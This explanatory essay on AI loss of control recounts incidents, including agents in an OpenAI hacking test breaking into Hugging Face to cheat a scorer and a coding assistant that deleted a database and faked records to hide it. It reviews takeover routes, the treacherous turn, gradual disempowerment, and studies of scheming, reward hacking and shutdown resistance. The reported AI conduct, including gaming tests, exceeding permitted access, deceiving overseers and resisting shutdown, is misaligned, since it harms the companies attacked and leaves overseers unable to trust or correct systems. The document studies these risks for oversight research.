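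Other companies have had similar incidents. Hindustan Times reports that between July and September Anthropic disclosed four in which models mistakenly had internet access during security tests. In one, a model reached a real business with a name similar to its fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records. The model seems to have roughly followed its instructions but targeted the wrong company. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more cases across all the major AI companies. It wants developers to log such cases systematically and submit the most serious to independent investigation.

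It is hard to know how common such incidents are. California's attorney general says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing, and the complaint alleges that it had made only 27 of these cases public. The total depends on how losing control is defined, and could include anything from a blocked attempt to an intrusion as serious as the one in July. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that tracks reported incidents across the industry, counted 11.3 a day in the 30 days to 7 August, slightly above the previous peak of 10.5 in March. The increase is weak evidence that agents were misbehaving more often, because the period includes the weeks of publicity about Hugging Face, when people were more likely to report incidents.

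### Who could see, stop and undo it

OpenAI set the goal of finding out how well its models could attack software. The agents replaced it with getting a pass mark by any available means, and several of them assigned work to hundreds of others. OpenAI kept the formal right to decide, since it could still change the goal or abandon the test. But for the nine days from 11 July, it was making decisions about the test it had set, while the agents were doing something else.

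Nobody could see the whole event while it was happening. Hugging Face could see the intrusion but not who was responsible for it. OpenAI had most of the relevant records, including tens of thousands of messages between its agents, but nobody there both had the job of reading them and knew what they meant. In some ways OpenAI was in a worse position than the Dutch officials who saw a model's scores but not the reasons for them. The officials at least knew that the model had selected a family, whereas OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face's announcement. OpenAI has since agreed to give four outside organisations access to its internal models and systems, and METR will assess its monitoring as part of this. That should help if the assessors can look for unnoticed incidents as well as study the ones OpenAI already knows about.

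Stopping the agents was easy by comparison, though OpenAI did not end the attack on Hugging Face. Many agents' runs finished early on 12 July, including those of all the main coordinators METR identified, and METR does not know why. Hugging Face cut off access the next day. When OpenAI acted on 20 July, it stopped the tests almost at once. Finding everything it needed to shut down took longer. It stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July, and four days later it shut down another version from the same family that it had missed. Ending a run did not end its effects, because later agents could use what earlier ones had left. The ability to shut agents down is much less useful to people who don't know when to use it or how many machines are involved.

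Hugging Face could repair its systems, but it could not undo the copying of its private code and data. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the company closed the routes the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced its credentials, and found no sign that anyone had altered public models or datasets. California alleges that this work occupied the company's security team for two weeks. Agents had already downloaded four of its private code repositories and some private data.

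Both companies could manage without these agents, but they would have found it much harder to manage without any AI. OpenAI shut down the test, and Hugging Face had never asked for it. People could switch the agents off by themselves, but they needed other AI systems to find out what the agents had done. Hugging Face used an AI model to reconstruct around 17,600 recorded events. It had to run a Chinese model on its own computers because commercial providers' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. METR's investigators also could not have read their transcripts in six days without AI.

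## How partial transfers could become a permanent loss

The investigators who used AI to reconstruct the July breach could still choose those tools and switch them off, so they kept control, though they exercised it through intermediaries. Researchers describe two main ways this kind of control could be lost completely. It could happen gradually, as people keep delegating decisions until they can no longer take them back, without any AI system attacking them. It could also happen suddenly, if an AI system takes control by force or deception.

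### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, set out the gradual route in six claims:

1. Governments, economies and other large social systems mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep these systems on their side in two ways. They act deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and the systems also depend on their work and thought.
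3. If AI does that work instead, the systems need people less, and both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems influence each other, so when one drifts away from what people want, it can pull the others with it.
6. If they drift far enough together, people lose the power to command resources or affect outcomes, and may even be unable to feed themselves.

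The argument depends mostly on the second claim. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, and payment for labour has stayed at around 60 per cent of GDP for over a century. The economy is mostly people producing things for other people. A shopper can reliably buy coffee because farmers, hauliers and baristas want her money, which she gets mainly by working. If AI systems did her work more cheaply, she would lose that income, and businesses would no longer have a reason to supply what she wants.

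Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and people could move to other work, but AI could eventually compete with people at nearly all mental work. In a simplified model in Kulveit and colleagues' paper, wages rise early in automation and collapse before it is complete. High wages during the transition would therefore not show that the danger had passed.

Governments need people too, as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and this need has often pushed them to extend education and political rights. *Rentier states*, which are funded by oil revenue or similar income, depend less on taxing their citizens and can ignore them more easily. A state funded by taxes on AI profits might be in the same position. If it had also automated its police and army, it would have no officers or soldiers who could refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

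The argument about culture is similar. Ideas used to need people to spread them, so an idea that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and repeat ideas to each other would allow such an idea to keep spreading without those communities.

The fifth claim partly explains why a healthy institution may not correct a drifting one. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. People can buy coffee again, which solves the economic problem. But the political problem becomes more dangerous, because people now depend on the state for their living just when the state has stopped depending on them for taxes.

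Rentier states are the closest thing to a real test of this argument, but they don't settle it. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that good institutions can outlast the dependence on citizens that helped to produce them. Pensioners do little paid work, yet many democracies treat them fairly generously, partly because they vote. But Norway and the countries that pay those pensions still need workers and soldiers. Nobody has observed a state that needed none of its citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the effect of the dependence hard to recognise. It also means that their central claim has little direct evidence.

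### Collapse, bad targets and influence-seeking

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *accumulative hypothesis* also describes a slow route. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarises it as a build-up of comparatively mild harms, including manipulation by AI assistants, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights, which weaken society until a chain of events causes an irreversible collapse. In contrast, the society that Kulveit and colleagues fear could keep working smoothly while people have less and less say in it. Making society more resilient would help against Kasirzadeh's danger but might not help against theirs, since a resilient system can also be hard to change.

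Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped invent a training method behind modern chatbots, described two ways civilisation could fail in his 2019 essay "What Failure Looks Like", which EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* discusses as related work. In the first, AI makes people much better at getting what they can measure than at getting what they want. A police force can lower reported crime by preventing crimes or by discouraging people from reporting them, and the second may well be easier for a powerful system told to lower the figure. The Dutch tax office's target for recovered money caused some of this damage without advanced AI. As more of society runs on such targets, the figures look excellent and people become less able to change course.

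In the second failure, training happens to produce systems that seek influence. They behave well while this gains them influence, and then many of them suddenly fail together, perhaps during a war or another crisis. By then, society has gradually come to depend on them too heavily to recover.

### A decline of 10 per cent a year

A decline in human control is different from a permanent loss of it. Suppose, hypothetically, that people's share of consequential decisions falls by 10 per cent a year. After 20 years, the share would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent, of what it was.

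Even after this decline, which looks like an almost complete loss of control, people would regain their full share in about 22 years if they increased it by 10 per cent a year. The loss becomes permanent only if something blocks the reversal. Suppose people can recover only while they still make at least 20 per cent of the decisions, perhaps because below that level too few of them know how. Their share falls below 20 per cent in the sixteenth year, and from then on they cannot regain control even if they decide to. Whether the loss is permanent then depends on the threshold, and no data exist from which to estimate one.

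The share of decisions people keep is also a crude measure, because some decisions matter far more than others. People who kept only 12 per cent of decisions, including the decision to end the arrangement, would be much better placed than people who kept 90 per cent but gave that one up.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make the same distinction without numbers in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*. They argue that delegation becomes permanent disempowerment only when people have no realistic way to restore their influence. They also say each step towards that point needs its own evidence, so evidence that people delegate heavily does not prove that they cannot reverse it.

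### What could block the way back

**Lost skills** are the most familiar way a partial transfer could become permanent. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a "capacity cascade", in which institutions keep moving their experts from long-term work to the latest crisis, and the experts leave. Once human capacity falls below a critical level, rebuilding the lost knowledge costs more than any institution will pay while an AI system is already doing the job. In the paper's simulation, capacity falls to that level within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 if institutions adopt some common safeguards. These times come from the assumptions of a model set in a future with human-level AI, not from measurements of real institutions.

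People may also stop learning a skill before AI can replace it. Few would spend ten years training for a profession they expect to vanish, and an employer who expects the same has little reason to train them. But lost skills seldom seem enough to make a loss of control permanent, because people can relearn them from books, recordings or the AI systems themselves. Lost skills prevent people from taking back control only where relearning takes longer than people can go without the service. Sahoo suggests reserving some important decisions for people, even if that is less efficient, because the ability to make them decays without practice.

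Even a country full of trained clerks might be unable to go back to running payments without AI, if AI had made its payment system far too large for clerks to run. This is **dependence**, and it concerns the size and arrangement of the system more than what people know. Jedlička points out that technologies often become locked in, whether or not they are the best available, because changing them is expensive and everyone has to change together. His example is railway gauges, the distance between the rails. People can escape such arrangements, as the United States did when it replaced more than twenty incompatible gauges with a single standard, despite the expense. With AI, the danger lies in systems that people couldn't replace without going months without food, money or power.

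**Competition** can prevent a return to human control even when people have the skills and a working alternative. A firm that goes back to slower human decisions may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a country that does so may fear for its security. Christiano has warned of the risks of not using AI when other companies and nations do, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). Larsen imagines an extreme case in *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, in which competition uses up every spare resource and leaves the space to whatever copies itself most efficiently.

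An agreement that rivals could verify would remove much of this pressure, though AI companies have found one difficult to arrange. Competition is also much weaker in some domains than in others. An army may feel it must match a faster enemy, but a family court doesn't lose its cases to a foreign court that uses AI. A society could therefore lose the ability to take military decisions back from AI while still being able to take back court decisions.

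The last way partial transfers could become permanent is **captured oversight**, where the people who should notice a problem depend on the systems they oversee, or on the companies that own those systems. BetaKit reports that Christiano expects large parts of AI development will soon be "extremely hard" for people to follow, so they will need AI to review other AI. Kulveit and colleagues foresee the same in government, and point out that AI companies already have a financial reason to oppose some regulation.

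Captured oversight is probably the most worrying of the four, because it could hide the others. Officials who learn about their own dependence from the system they depend on may never find out how bad it is. Using AI in oversight doesn't have to lead to this. A reviewing system from a different developer could help a lot if it doesn't miss the same problems as the first and some people can still check its work.

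Each of the four problems has a remedy, but one problem can block another's remedy. Retraining staff would restore lost skills, unless competition makes it unaffordable. An international agreement would ease competition, unless the officials who would have to negotiate it have been told that nothing is wrong. A permanent loss therefore seems much more likely if several of these problems occur together than if only one does. Even so, the problems so far give reason to think that regaining control would be slow and expensive, which is a much weaker claim than that no amount of effort would be enough.

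### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, doubts that people would stand by while all this happened. In his critique of August 2026, he argues that Kasirzadeh, and Kulveit and colleagues, describe plenty of feedback that speeds up the decline but none that slows it. He says they treat society as passive, when people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Resistance to AI already includes strikes, hunger strikes and attempts to sabotage training data. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, and may organise better than weavers could.

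He also thinks a uniform worldwide slide into disempowerment is unlikely, because the European Union has stronger protection for workers and the Chinese state keeps tighter control over how companies use AI. Within countries, he imagines conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the technology, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost theirs. He uses the term *social singularity* for an upheaval caused by the expectation of very powerful AI, before such AI exists, that is large enough to change how AI develops. Predictions of disempowerment could help to prevent it by contributing to such an upheaval.

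The charge of ignoring resistance is slightly overstated, since Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and whether institutions would check each other. They answer that people would try to use the state and culture to protect their economic position, while companies would use their growing wealth to influence both in the opposite direction. But they write very little about how this conflict would develop, and Jedlička is right that it could develop in many ways.

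The best reply to him comes from the second of the six claims. Resistance needs leverage, and people have leverage because others need them. A strike hurts an employer who cannot replace the strikers, and a revolt threatens a government whose soldiers might join it. AI could remove both kinds of leverage by replacing the workers and the soldiers. The Luddites failed to stop the machines even though industry still needed a great deal of human labour. Hollywood's screenwriters won limits on the use of AI in 2023, when the studios could not yet make their programmes without writers. The differences between countries also offer limited comfort, because a country that restrains AI may lose power to one that doesn't.

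Much therefore depends on when people resist. If they organise while employers and governments still need them, they can win lasting protections. But if wages rise in the early years, as in the simplified model, many people may see no reason to organise until it is too late. Jedlička's point about expectations suggests that resistance may come early, because people are already protesting about things that AI cannot yet do. He concedes, though, that the decline could continue for a long time before any unrest, that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order, and that people could still lose control permanently. His critique makes a smooth, unopposed decline considerably less plausible, but it does much less to rule out the possibility that people resist and lose.

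### Behaving well until it can win

A well-known argument that control could be lost suddenly is the *treacherous turn*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. If an AI system understands its own situation and has goals that conflict with its developers' goals, it has a good reason to cooperate while it is weak, because the developers would correct it or shut it down if it didn't. That reason disappears once the system is powerful enough to defeat any attempt to stop it. Until then, a trustworthy system and a patient, hostile one would both behave well, so people could not tell them apart by their record.

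The argument depends on several conditions all being met. The system must have goals that extend beyond its current task, and achieving them must conflict with what people want. It must be able to hide this conflict consistently, including during tests. It must then gain enough power to win before anyone discovers the conflict by other means.

In *The case for AI catastrophe, in four steps*, linch (2026) begins by arguing that the largest technology companies are trying to build systems better than people at almost every task that matters economically or militarily. Developers can only grow and shape such systems, linch argues, and hope that the shaping holds. Sienicki and Sienicki add that a dangerous system would not need to be conscious or hate anybody. More computing power, more money and continued operation are useful for many goals, so a system could seek them only as a means to something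 else. They note that a capable system wouldn't necessarily do this, since it depends on the system's goal and the constraints around it.

A common objection is that a system would have to know when it could win. Less capable systems would misjudge this, try too early and give people a warning. The agents that attacked Hugging Face support this objection, because they didn't wait. They are evidence that training can produce goals that conflict with what developers want, but also that current systems are not patient. However, developers may respond to a warning by training away only the cheating they can see. Models that developers penalise for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, according to *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026).

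Critics also object that intelligence is not the same as power. A clever program still needs money, machines and cooperation from people, which others control at the start. Christiano answers that AI systems could gain advantages through hacking, political persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons. Of these, hacking has by far the strongest evidence as a way for an agent to gain resources without permission, though taking over a government would require much more.

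Another difficulty is that the argument seems to leave no behaviour that could reassure anyone, because misbehaviour counts against the system but cooperation doesn't count in its favour. The argument could still be right, but reassuring evidence would have to come from something other than an ordinary record of good conduct, such as the system's internal workings.

### From a test score to a takeover

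Christiano's own account of the sudden route requires less scheming at the start. Training rewards high scores, so it may produce a system that pursues them as a goal. If a task is hard enough, the surest way to get a high score is to control whatever does the grading. People would object, so the system would also have to avoid being caught, perhaps by secretly gaining control of the company's computers. It would then have to protect that control from the company, and eventually from the police and the government. Each step follows from the one before it, and only the later ones look like an attempt to take over.

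The blogger thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, accepts this reasoning but suspects that many people will doubt that a local break-in could grow into something humanity could not recover from. Their doubt is reasonable, because the process could end at any step. The system might get its score and stop, or decide that going further was too risky. Thezvi also suggests that people might notice in time.

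Christiano thinks the Hugging Face breach followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt. The main difference, in his view, is that the agents showed no sign of seeing people as obstacles to overcome or of wanting to take over completely. That difference is large, so the breach is only weak evidence for the later steps of a takeover. It is good evidence for the early steps, in which agents target the grading and break into computers to do so.

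### Christiano's definition and his estimates

Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation in September 2026, wrote in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) of a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. According to Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, Christiano expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if developers build it without much more reliable ways of giving it the right goals.

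In November he gave three public lectures in Toronto, speaking for himself and not for the board. He defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots" on Earth as humans do today. Anyone who wanted to stop them, even Donald Trump, would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the American military. This would be a full loss of control in almost every domain at once, and it requires AI systems with goals of their own. A society that people had gradually lost control of would not necessarily count, so his estimates leave out much of the risk of gradual loss.

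He considers the risk of a takeover within three years "high". He thinks the chance would be "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He hopes the real figure is much lower, since they won't go quite that fast, but he believes the risk is exceptionally high even with realistic policies.

Longterm Wiki's summary and Fortune's *AI has a '10 or 20% chance' of conquering humanity* (2023) give his earlier estimates, and Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) gives those from September 2026. Two other researchers have made forecasts about extinction, a narrower outcome. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026) reports the figure from Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate after whom the lectures are named. Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru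 din conducerea OpenAI* reports the one from Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety-testing team at Anthropic.

| Forecaster and date | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | AI takeover | None given | 22% |
| Christiano, 2023 | Takeover in which many or most people die | None given | 10–20% |
| Hinton, December 2024 | AI causes human extinction | 30 years | 10–20% |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills everyone | 10 years | Over 10% |
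| Christiano, September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control | 1 year | 4% |
| Christiano, September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control | 3 years | 15% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Takeover | 1 year | More like 10% than 1% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Takeover, if developers go as fast as they can | None given | About 50% |

The figures look inconsistent mainly because they cover different events, periods and conditions. The two from September are consistent with each other. If the chance is 4 per cent in the first year and 15 per cent over three years, the chance in each of the other two years is about 6 per cent, provided the event has not already happened. This matches his remark that much of the risk lies further in the future.

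The rise between September and November may be smaller than it looks. The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, is more exact than the board member's statement to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk was more like 10 per cent than 1 per cent. His earlier estimate of 4 per cent already fits that statement if one compares ratios, since 4 is four times 1 but 10 is only two and a half times 4. He did say, though, that events in the previous two months had changed his mind about how fast AI could advance, and that the risk would be well above 10 per cent if developers took no precautions that slowed them down.

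The bigger change in Christiano's forecast since 2023 is its timing. That year, in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, Patel called Christiano's timelines for advanced AI relatively modest, at 15 per cent by 2030 and 40 per cent by 2040. Christiano now gives about one chance in three of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. One of his reasons is a test of freelance jobs that take people around ten hours. Infobae reports that AI systems did fewer than 2 per cent of these jobs acceptably a year ago and now do about 40 per cent. He also believes that AI brought more progress in mathematics in October than the previous decade had. These are reasons to expect more capable systems soon, but they are weaker evidence about whether such systems would try to take over, which is the more disputed part of his forecast.

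Christiano himself says that no model or set of past cases could produce a proper probability, and that "any number we give is an expression of someone's subjective opinion". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) also says there is no scientific way to calculate the odds of AI killing off humanity. The AI researcher Gary Marcus disputes the alarm more directly. According to Antena 3, he accepts that AI could worsen serious dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but sees no credible scenario in which humanity dies out in the near future. His objection is about extinction, and a takeover could in principle leave people alive.

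Infobae also reports Gizmodo's remark that some AI safety organisations raise money and benefit from a sense of urgency, though Gizmodo thought it cynical to consider only that motive. Christiano's forecasts deserve some weight because he knows the technology well and has seen AI development from inside both a company and the government. But they are still one person's judgement about something that has never happened, and a year without it would be little evidence against an estimate of 4 per cent.

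### How delegation makes a seizure easier

An AI system that wanted to take over a country today would have to break into most of the systems it needed. If AI systems already ran the payments, directed the drones and drafted the orders, they would already have much of that access. Fewer people would also be able to refuse to cooperate. Coups have failed because soldiers stayed in their barracks or officials ignored instructions. A government that had replaced both with AI would have lost that protection without noticing any change in its daily work.

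Stopping the system would also be more disruptive. People can switch off an agent that does research, but they may hesitate for days over one that keeps hospitals supplied, and a fast-moving system could take advantage of the delay. Captured oversight makes this worse, because the warning might have to come from another AI system. The changes that make the gradual route hard to reverse therefore also help a seizure succeed, and the seizure could then remove any remaining chance of reversal. The second failure Christiano described in 2019 follows this pattern, with dependence growing for years until a crisis reveals that nobody can do without the systems that have failed.

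The two routes can also work against each other. A failed takeover would frighten people, and they might take back many decisions they would otherwise have left to AI. A system that expected people to hand it authority anyway would have less reason to risk seizing it.

Delegation could also be slower than AI progress. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* treats regulation as a very strong reason to expect a long gap before advanced AI spreads through the workplace. During that gap, a system might be clever enough to plan a takeover but lack access to much of what it would need to carry it out. The gap would not protect people from a system that could get that access itself.

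These risks don't rule out all delegation. In the typical future Christiano described to Patel in 2023, groups of people still competed while AI systems increasingly did the earning and fighting for them. The danger depends on which powers people hand over and whether they can take each one back separately. A government that uses unrelated AI systems for its taxes and its power grid is harder to seize than one that uses the same system for both, as long as its staff can shut either down without losing the other.

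### When less control might be better

All this assumes that people ought to keep control. The philosopher Sven Nyholm questions that assumption because controlling another person can be slavery. If some AI systems became persons in the morally important sense, complete control over them could be wrong for the same reason. Nyholm thinks even robots that only resemble people raise a problem, because controlling them may symbolise one person controlling another.

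Daniela Vacek, also a philosopher, replies that control over a person is not always wrong. Some relationships in which one person answers for another, or acts on another's behalf, involve considerable control that can be acceptable or even desirable, as with parents and young children. If so, a robot's resemblance to a human being is not enough to make control over it wrong. Vacek also suggests that people should aim for considerable rather than complete control over AI.

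Vacek's reply seems right about the symbolic problem, and it suits mediated control, since a person who works through an intermediary never has complete control. It is less reassuring if some AI systems are persons. A parent's control over a child is supposed to end, but many people would want to keep the power to shut down an AI system for as long as it existed. If such systems deserved freedom, granting it might mean giving up control that people had no right to take back. That would be a reason to find out whether AI systems are persons before anyone makes them impossible to switch off.

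## What evidence would show that control has been lost

Watching an AI system run smoothly does not show whether people could still switch it off. Suppose two cities let AI systems manage their water supply, and nobody in either city has overruled them for five years. Engineers in one city could take over within an hour, but in the other, the last engineer who knew how to work the valves by hand has retired. The two cities' records would look the same, because the cities differ in what would happen if somebody tried to take over.

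The best evidence of whether people have lost control of a system comes from attempts to override or stop it. People have little reason to try either when a system works well, so this evidence tends to be scarcest for the systems they trust most.

Operators may also depend on a system for the reports they use to judge it. The Institute for Security and Technology describes a coding assistant that deleted a live database in 2025. The assistant then generated over 4,000 records of users who did not exist, which hid the deletion, and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data. The institute interprets this as an attempt to avoid correction, but the assistant may have produced plausible records and a plausible answer without checking either, as language models often do. Under either explanation, the operator could not rely on the assistant's reports.

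### How good the laboratory evidence is

Researchers can build an artificial emergency in which a model has the chance to deceive people or resist shutdown. Uuk and colleagues examined 19 studies to assess how much such experiments prove. The studies tested for eight properties that writers on loss of control think an AI system would need to escape human control.

They judged each study on three kinds of validity. *Construct validity* is whether the test measures the property rather than something that resembles it. A model that recognises a test question may understand its situation, or may have seen the question in training. *Content validity* is whether the test covers the whole property. A replication test that checks whether a model can copy its files, but not whether it can obtain a computer to run them on, leaves out an important part. *External validity* is whether the result would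 hold outside the test.

Three of the six authors independently rated each study as "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient" on each kind of validity, and the majority rating was used. A single "insufficient" rating made the study's evidence *speculative*. If most ratings were "proceed with caution", the property counted as *weakly plausible* when the study found evidence for it and *weakly implausible* when it found evidence against it. "Highly" replaced "weakly" only if the study had at least two "reasonable" ratings.

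Some studies tested several properties, so there were 25 assessments. Sixteen were rated weakly plausible, four weakly implausible, four speculative and one highly implausible. Uuk and colleagues also worked out how a stricter or more lenient rater might have judged each property.

| Property | What the system would do | Assessments for and against | Judgement | Stricter rater | More lenient rater |
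|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Plan and act on its own | 3 for, 0 against | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Copy itself and keep the copies running | 1 for, 1 against | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Pursue a goal that matched the intended one only in training | 1 for, 0 against | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
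| Persuasion | Change people's minds | 2 for, 0 against | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | Exploit flaws in how training rewards it | 2 for, 0 against | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Resist shutdown | 2 for, 0 against | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Know what it is and what situation it is in | 3 for, 3 against | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
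| Strategic deception | Create false beliefs to achieve something | 6 for, 1 against | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

The overall verdict of "weakly plausible" is a grade of the evidence, so it doesn't imply that loss of control is unlikely. A blurred photograph is weak evidence that a particular man was at a burglary, but it doesn't show that he was probably elsewhere. Uuk and colleagues did not calculate the verdict from the eight judgements, because nobody has a tested model of how the properties would combine.

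The evidence on autonomous replication is speculative because the two studies contradict each other. Neither showed a model keeping itself running through a realistic series of obstacles, such as having to pay for computers and avoid detection.

Situational awareness is the only property that the evidence, on balance, suggests models lack. The only study with two "reasonable" ratings found that models failed its situational awareness tasks. This judgement is probably out of date. Uuk and colleagues stopped looking for studies in August 2025, and in September OpenAI and Apollo Research published tests in which models often wrote in their reasoning that they were being evaluated. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of this. If so, a reassuring result in a test of any other property may be partly due to the model recognising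 that it was being tested.

Besides its age, the assessment is limited by its bias towards influential studies, which are more likely to report striking results. Its weak verdict is more notable because the selection favoured alarming findings. The three raters were also less independent than they seem, because AI systems suggested possible flaws in each study and nothing strictly prevented the raters from seeing these suggestions before they scored.

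None of the 25 assessments rated external validity as "reasonable", and Uuk and colleagues doubt that responsible research could ever achieve that rating for the most dangerous properties. For example, the most realistic test of whether a model can spread across the internet would be to let it try. The Hugging Face breach accidentally provided some of the missing evidence. Because it happened on a real company's systems, it greatly strengthens the case that agents can act on their own and will try to cheat a scorer outside an artificial setting. It provides much less evidence about self-preservation, because the agents were trying to pass a test.

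Summerfield and colleagues (2025), whom Uuk and colleagues cite, compare research on scheming AI to the ape language studies of the 1970s and warn against attributing human-like strategy to behaviour that may have a simpler explanation. Their warning is a good reason to be cautious about explaining why a model disabled a shutdown script, but it matters less for judging whether people could have stopped the model.

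Uuk and colleagues leave out passive loss and delegated control, so even a much stronger verdict would not cover an office that has stopped checking its software. They argue that weak evidence of a possibly irreversible harm is a reason to look for better evidence, not to dismiss the harm, though they accept that overestimating the risk could divert regulators from harms with better evidence. Their argument applies at least as well to passive loss, since measuring whether officials still catch mistakes requires few resources and endangers nobody.

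### Seven warning indicators

During the Cold War, intelligence analysts listed in advance what an enemy would do before attacking, such as moving troops, and then watched for it. The Institute for Security and Technology applied this method to AI in February 2026. It distinguishes an *indicator*, a kind of behaviour to watch for, from an *indication*, a documented case of that behaviour. It lists seven indicators:

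- scheming, which means covertly pursuing a goal while appearing to cooperate
- manipulation, especially of vulnerable people
- deception
- self-preservation
- unauthorised resource acquisition, such as gaining access or permissions that nobody granted
- goal misgeneralisation
- drift, the gradual loss of safe behaviour after release

The institute found indications of all seven in experiments, academic research or everyday use. Its example of goal misgeneralisation is a program that learned to play a platform game in which the coin was always at the far right of the level. When researchers moved the coin to the middle, the program ignored it and kept going right. It had learned to reach the end of the level, which researchers could not have discovered by testing it with the coin in its usual place.

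Manipulation can be just as hard to notice. In one study, language models learned to manipulate vulnerable users while behaving properly with everyone else, even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable. At that rate, a test on 100 randomly chosen users would have about a 13 per cent chance of including no vulnerable users (0.98¹⁰⁰).

The institute's warning levels run from 0 to 5. At Level 1, indications appear only in research. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in everyday use, and Level 3 includes consistent patterns across different uses. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, several indicators in a single case, concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5, control has failed. The institute takes no position on the current level.

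The scale predates the Hugging Face breach, which is hard to place on it. The agents gained unauthorised access, tried to deceive a scorer and did measurable harm, which suggests Level 4. But they were taking part in a test, and the first condition of Level 4 is widespread incidents in everyday use. The scale connects its conditions with "and/or", so careful readers could easily disagree about the level. It is probably more useful for agreeing in advance on how to respond than for measuring how bad things are.

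All seven indicators concern what an AI system does, so none would show that officials have stopped reading files or that the last person who could do a job by hand has left. Yet the institute expects loss of control to emerge gradually, as AI systems gain influence over decisions. The scale also covers only general-purpose AI, so it excludes the Dutch risk model and the trading programs of 2010. A low level can also mean that a system is hiding its behaviour well.

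### Looking for incidents from outside

In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) investigate what outsiders could notice without access to companies' internal records. They apply open-source intelligence, which draws conclusions from public information. After interviewing 14 specialists, they list 12 kinds of trace that an uncontrolled system might leave and rate how feasible and valuable it would be to detect each one.

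One of the most feasible sources of evidence is what users post about their own conversations with AI systems. The Loss of Control Observatory, run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, collected over 183,000 publicly shared transcripts and found 698 credible incidents related to scheming between October 2025 and March 2026. The last month had 4.9 times as many incidents as the first. The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press coverage, reports over 300 incidents in July, nearly double the number in June.

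But the daily rate had been almost as high in March. The counts also include only incidents that users noticed and chose to publish, and they aren't adjusted for growth in use. If people gave agents twice as many tasks, incidents could double without any agent becoming less reliable. The counts are good evidence that such behaviour happens outside laboratories, but they don't reliably measure how often it happens.

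The specialists had most confidence in monitoring network traffic to the few companies that run the most capable models. An escaped agent needs a lot of computing power to reason, and few places have enough. Such monitoring would not detect an agent running entirely on its own machines. It would probably not have exposed the July agents early either, because they used OpenAI's models on OpenAI's network, where such traffic is normal.

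A system's output can also be evidence. Bollinger and colleagues recommend looking for systems that do far more than a task requires, or that use great sophistication for a trivial purpose. Breaking into Hugging Face to pass a test fits this description well, but the company could see only the break-in. It would have needed to know about the test to notice the mismatch.

They also consider a legitimately deployed AI system that gradually goes beyond what its operators intended, which requires no new capability. Budgets, procurement records and regulatory filings could provide evidence of this. If a council dismissed its caseworkers while renewing its contract for the software that assists them, the public could see that it was growing more dependent on the software, but not whether the remaining staff could cope without it. Bollinger and colleagues point out that people review an agent's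 work less critically as the agent proves useful, so monitors need to watch the people too.

They accept that open sources cannot reveal a loss of control in real time or with high confidence, because companies hold most of the best evidence. They published their methods in June 2026 without testing them on a confirmed case. The July breach is now such a case, and testing each of the 12 traces against it would be a good way to find out which are worth monitoring.

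### Working backwards from the harm

Barrett and colleagues apply a safety engineering method called STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) to AI. The method starts with the arrangements for control rather than the AI system's behaviour. It is based on STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a theory that treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even if every component works as designed. STPA has four steps, which might go as follows for OpenAI's hacking test.

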